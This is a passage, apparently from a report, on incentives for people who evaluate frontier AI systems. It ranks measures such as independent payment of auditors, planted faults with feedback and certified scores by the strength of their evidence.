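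In the model, future employers still see the worker's own "confidential" rating, and without that she would have no career incentive, so the model is not an argument for secrecy. Many AI evaluators are in that position now because their best work is secret. A public score would strengthen their incentive, though a certified score that each evaluator could show to employers would strengthen it more. In a field as small as frontier testing, the same few employers would probably see everyone's certified scores anyway.

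### Which measures have the best evidence?

The table ranks the measures by how well the evidence shows that they improve evaluators' work. It includes three from earlier sections for comparison.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent choice and payment of auditors, with re-checks | Two-year randomised experiment on working auditors | Can't separate the parts |
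| 2 | Planted faults with quick feedback | Experiments on airport screeners and other searchers | Single sessions, and perhaps more false alarms |
| 3 | More time per case | Patent examiners' records over a decade | Not randomised, and supervision changed too |
| 4 | Inspection and rotation | Financial auditors' records and stated plans | Mixed results |
| 5 | Bonuses that grow with seniority | Chief executives' pay | Shows what firms pay, not what effort they get |
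| 6 | Certified or public scores | Theory | No test on evaluators |

Planted faults would rank first if the aim were only to detect whether an evaluator is becoming less careful. The evidence about software graders comes from randomised experiments, but the ranking leaves it out because it is too far removed from evaluation work.

The table omits recording how often people follow AI advice because the best evidence suggests that showing the record to whoever decides on rehiring makes verdicts less accurate. An employer that needs the record for something else, such as tracing how a fault got through, can keep it for that purpose and judge its evaluators on how often they were right.
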